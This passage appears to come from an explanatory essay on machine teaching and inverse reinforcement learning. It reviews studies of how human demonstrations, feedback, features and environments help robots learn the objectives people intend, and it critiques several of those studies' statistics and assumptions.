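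On the practised skill, the guided group's rewards ended up 83% closer to the ideal, and the error in the robot's movements fell by 89%. The group without feedback did not improve significantly. On the second skill, the error in people's rewards fell by 64% and the error in the robot's movements by 70%. Sun and colleagues present the 70% drop as evidence that the training transfers, but its p-value is 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. They suggest that several ways of moving earn the same total reward on this task, which makes the robot's path a poor measure of how well someone taught it.

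The 64% fall has a far smaller p-value, about five in a billion, which is too small for the Wilcoxon test that Sun and colleagues used to produce from ten people. They presumably counted each of the 80 rewards as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty because one person's eight answers tend to resemble each other.

Besides differing in length from the 2012 guidance, this training corrects each attempt, so people can improve without being able to state any principle. The 2012 instructions gave people a written principle to apply to each map themselves, and the applet gave no feedback on the paths they submitted. But training with feedback requires someone to already know the right answers for the practice task, whereas the same written paragraph was used for four tasks.

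Feedback also helped Sun's participants learn the objective, whereas Cakmak and Lopes told their 2012 participants the objective from the start and tested only how well they could convey it. Sun's reward function penalised large movements so heavily that a single big move straight to the target earned the lowest possible reward, which nobody could be expected to guess. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning what the experimenters wanted the robot to do. That knowledge also applied to the second skill, which penalised large movements in the same way.

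In Sun's study, the experimenters chose every position and movement in the demonstrations, and participants only assigned the rewards. The study it builds on, *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), did let people choose the robot's actions. Novices drew the force that a robot arm should apply and then saw the correct force. The paper reports average improvements of 79% on the practised skill and 64% on a new one. But the researchers again selected the positions in advance, partly because earlier research had found that people struggle to choose informative ones. The 2012 task consisted entirely of making that choice, and neither study tests whether practice would make people better at it.

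## What does this suggest about conveying objectives to machines?

Cakmak and Lopes hoped that automatic tutors could help with flying lessons, surgical training, physical rehabilitation and surveillance training, and that advice drawn from the algorithm would help people train personal robots and virtual assistants. They made no argument about the risks of AI. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, took up the work later because demonstrations are one way to tell a machine what a person wants.

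### Teaching as a by-product of cooperation

In ordinary IRL, the machine watches someone who acts as if the machine weren't there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this rules out much of what a good teacher does. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where to find the spare coffee. They propose a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is written into the game as a goal.

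They distinguish their work from the 2012 paper's optimal teaching, which makes efficient learning the objective. In their game, efficient learning results from both players trying to earn as much reward as possible. They describe the 2012 algorithm as an approximate strategy for the human player that greedily reduces the robot's uncertainty.

The distinction matters when teaching requires the human to give up some immediate value. In one example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on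 the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. This works even if the robot runs ordinary IRL, because making one of each is optimal only when the two are equally valuable. The 2012 algorithm could never choose this demonstration, since it selects only among optimal paths.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted on what it had learned. An "expert" human collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" human also tried to match the feature counts that the robot would expect from the true weights, by choosing the path τ that maximises

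w·μ(τ) − η|μ(w) − μ(τ)|²,

where μ(τ) is the path's feature counts, μ(w) is the expected counts and η sets how much communication matters. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive path visited both.

Across 500 random sets of weights, with either three or ten features, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, the reward a robot loses by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. The difference was far too consistent to be due to chance (F > 962 on all three measures of success). But both humans were simulated by programs, and the instructive one was built with knowledge of how the robot learned. Ho and colleagues found that real people also take detours when someone is learning from them, though those detours didn't lose them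 any points.

### Knowing the weights

The 2012 algorithm needs the true weights as input, and anyone who has them could usually give them to the robot directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, that if we could write down the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. When the learner is a machine, the algorithm is therefore useful mainly as a benchmark and a source of advice, and it can't help someone who is unable to state the objective.

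The human study also needed the weights, because the applet used them to draw the optimal paths. The written guidance contains no weights, so it might help someone who recognises good behaviour but can't specify the weights behind it. However, to follow it, that person would have to find close choices, which takes a fair idea of their own trade-offs. Cakmak and Lopes didn't test the guidance on people with objectives of their own.

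### What the learner assumes about its teacher

A learner can draw different conclusions from the same demonstration, depending on how it expects its teacher to behave. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects the human to act randomly, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that make the same path best.

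Brown and Niekum built a learner, BIO-IRL, that assumes its demonstrator is a skilled teacher. An ordinary Bayesian learner scores each candidate reward by how well it explains the teacher's actions. BIO-IRL also measures how well the demonstration would teach that reward. For each candidate, it uses their teaching algorithm, SCOT, to find a near-optimal lesson of the same length and calculates the gap in informativeness between that lesson and the demonstration. It multiplies the ordinary score by e^(−λ·gap), where λ represents the learner's confidence in its teacher, so setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary learner.

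Cakmak and Lopes give the example of a chain of orange, white and black states with two actions in each. The teacher's single demonstration fits several policies, which an ordinary learner rates equally. BIO-IRL favours the policy for a teacher who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. A teacher who liked black best would have done better to demonstrate a path from the far left to the far right, so the fact that the teacher didn't is evidence against a preference for black.

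BIO-IRL also learned faster than the ordinary learner in a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, tested with 50 random rewards. But SCOT generated the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved as BIO-IRL assumes. Most of the unguided people in the 2012 study did not choose demonstrations that well, and a learner with a high λ could draw false conclusions from the absence of paths that a person had not thought to show.

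Learners also differ in what they can do. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019), Lopes and Francisco Melo, a co-author of Lopes's 2009 paper, asked when one set of demonstrations can teach the same reward to several different learners.

Suppose a learner can move to a nearby state that gives a reward of 1 per step, or travel through another state to a distant one that gives 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the nearby state is worth 9 at the start and the distant one 16.2. But if a second learner's first step towards the distant state succeeds only 5% of the time, the distant state is worth only 5.6 to that learner, which should choose the nearby one. If the second learner were shown a demonstration of the longer route, it would take that route to be the best one for itself and so overestimate the distant reward.

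Lopes and Melo conclude that a shared demonstration can teach two learners if and only if the same policy is optimal for both. The "only if" is too strong, as a construction from one of their own proofs shows. There are two rooms, and the first is better. In the second room, the same button takes either learner to the first. In the first room, one learner has to press the left button to stay and the other has to press the right. Demonstrating the button press in the second room shows both learners that the first room is better, and each can work out how to stay there. A shared demonstration is bound to mislead a learner only if it includes a state where the two should act differently.

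Lopes and Melo's algorithm shows the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone and gives each learner the rest separately. In a model of toothbrushing where one learner can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at once, both learners learned the task perfectly with 11% less demonstration than separate lessons required. When both learners got the same lesson, designed for only one of them, the loss was 4% of the achievable reward with one lesson and 50% with the other. Sharing demonstrations didn't reduce the amount of demonstration needed in a model of addition where some pupils should write down the carried digit and others can remember it. The method requires an exact model of every learner, which Lopes and Melo acknowledge is a problem when the learners are people.

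### Features the learner can't observe

A human driver may care about things that a car's sensors don't register. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm this kind of mismatch could do. Let A be the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner observes, and scale the true weights w to length 1. The teaching risk is

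ρ = max { w·v : Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1 }.

Here v is a change in the feature counts that the learner can't detect, and the risk ρ is the most that such a change of length at most 1 could affect the true reward. If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts in every way it can observe, its true reward differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their actual feature counts. The risk is 0 if the learner can observe everything that affects the true reward.

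The best behaviour isn't always the safest demonstration. In their smallest example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, which has a reward of 0, so the risk takes its maximum value of 1. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the first two, which earns −0.75. A teacher who instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right earns only 0.25, but the worst the learner can then do is copy the mirror image and earn −0.25.

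Haug and colleagues suggest teaching the learner new features, for instance by adding a sensor. Their method repeatedly adds the available feature that lowers the risk most. On random grids with 100 true features, it worked much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's progress with every possible feature, which took far longer. Learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. But the teacher needs to know the true weights and what the learner can observe. Someone who doesn't realise that a robot is missing a feature won't think to add it.

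### What an environment can reveal

A learner with the right features still needs an environment where those features matter. The second map in the 2012 study has no dark ground, so no number of demonstrations there could convey the penalty for crossing it. Larian and colleagues prove this more generally. If paths in a second environment differ in feature counts in a way that no combination of the differences between paths in the first can produce, then some false reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

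To prove it, they change the true weights in a direction at right angles to every difference in the first environment. However large the change, all comparisons between paths there stay the same, but a large enough change reverses a comparison in the second environment. The reversed comparison may be between two bad paths, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't always affect what a robot does.

They also compare demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, correcting the robot's path and pressing an emergency stop. A comparison provides only one inequality, while a demonstration can provide many. On a small grid with two features, random demonstrations left the least ambiguity for every amount of feedback tested from one to 20 pieces, though comparisons came close from about 15. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity because they can rank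 two bad paths, or paths from different starting points, whereas demonstrations establish only that the best path from a given start is at least as good as the others from there.

Their teaching method, HSCOT, first chooses a few environments that together provide all the available inequalities, then chooses feedback within them. They ran it on 50 grids and 50 layouts with lava to avoid, holding out ten of each for testing. Averaged over ten repetitions, HSCOT left zero regret on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen lava layouts. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some regret in every case. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava layouts. Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback, requiring 12 lava layouts.

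Larian and colleagues conclude from these results that choosing the environments well is critical. But the random baseline chose both the environments and the feedback at random, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In addition, the teacher was a program that knew the true weights and made no mistakes.

### What people leave out

Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies such ambiguous features and asks about them.

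Their method calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so high variance suggests that they neglected it. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the method compares each variance with those of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to that feature. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that focus on it. When it estimates the weights, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest. The method could miss a neglected feature if the training scenes kept it from varying much.

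Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. The participants all knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Each person taught the robot after a plain request, after watching its current attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the detection method.

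Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its attempt. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred the plain request.

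Most of the improvement seems to come from how the robot used the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature made the reward worse by 0.017, about the same as the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. The weighting is justified only if the robot has information about what the person was attending to, and naming the feature provides some.

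The request was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, some people kept as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

### Better teachers or better questions

A learner that chooses its own question doesn't know the answer, so on average it can do no better than halve the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the objective can sometimes choose a comparison that eliminates three quarters of them. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations (*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, 2026), a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner asking its own questions. That is a much smaller advantage than a teacher has in the threshold problem.

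The advantage of well-chosen demonstrations is also easy to lose. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they spent time on things the learner already knew, and lost part of the advantage. They regained some of it when the learner told each teacher something it had already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people alternate with a simulated co-teacher. The learner ended up closer to the true reward when it chose statements to correct the person's outdated beliefs about what it knew than when it summarised its own beliefs or said nothing. But when only the improvement from people's own teaching was measured, the corrective statements did better than silence and no better than summaries.

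Letting the learner ask questions also helps when people can't state their objective, because to answer, a person only has to recognise the better of two paths. Choosing the most informative pair takes something close to knowledge of the weights. A question can remind a teacher of a feature they have neglected, but a learner can ask only about features it already represents. If a car has no sensor for something its owner cares about, the owner has to notice the gap.
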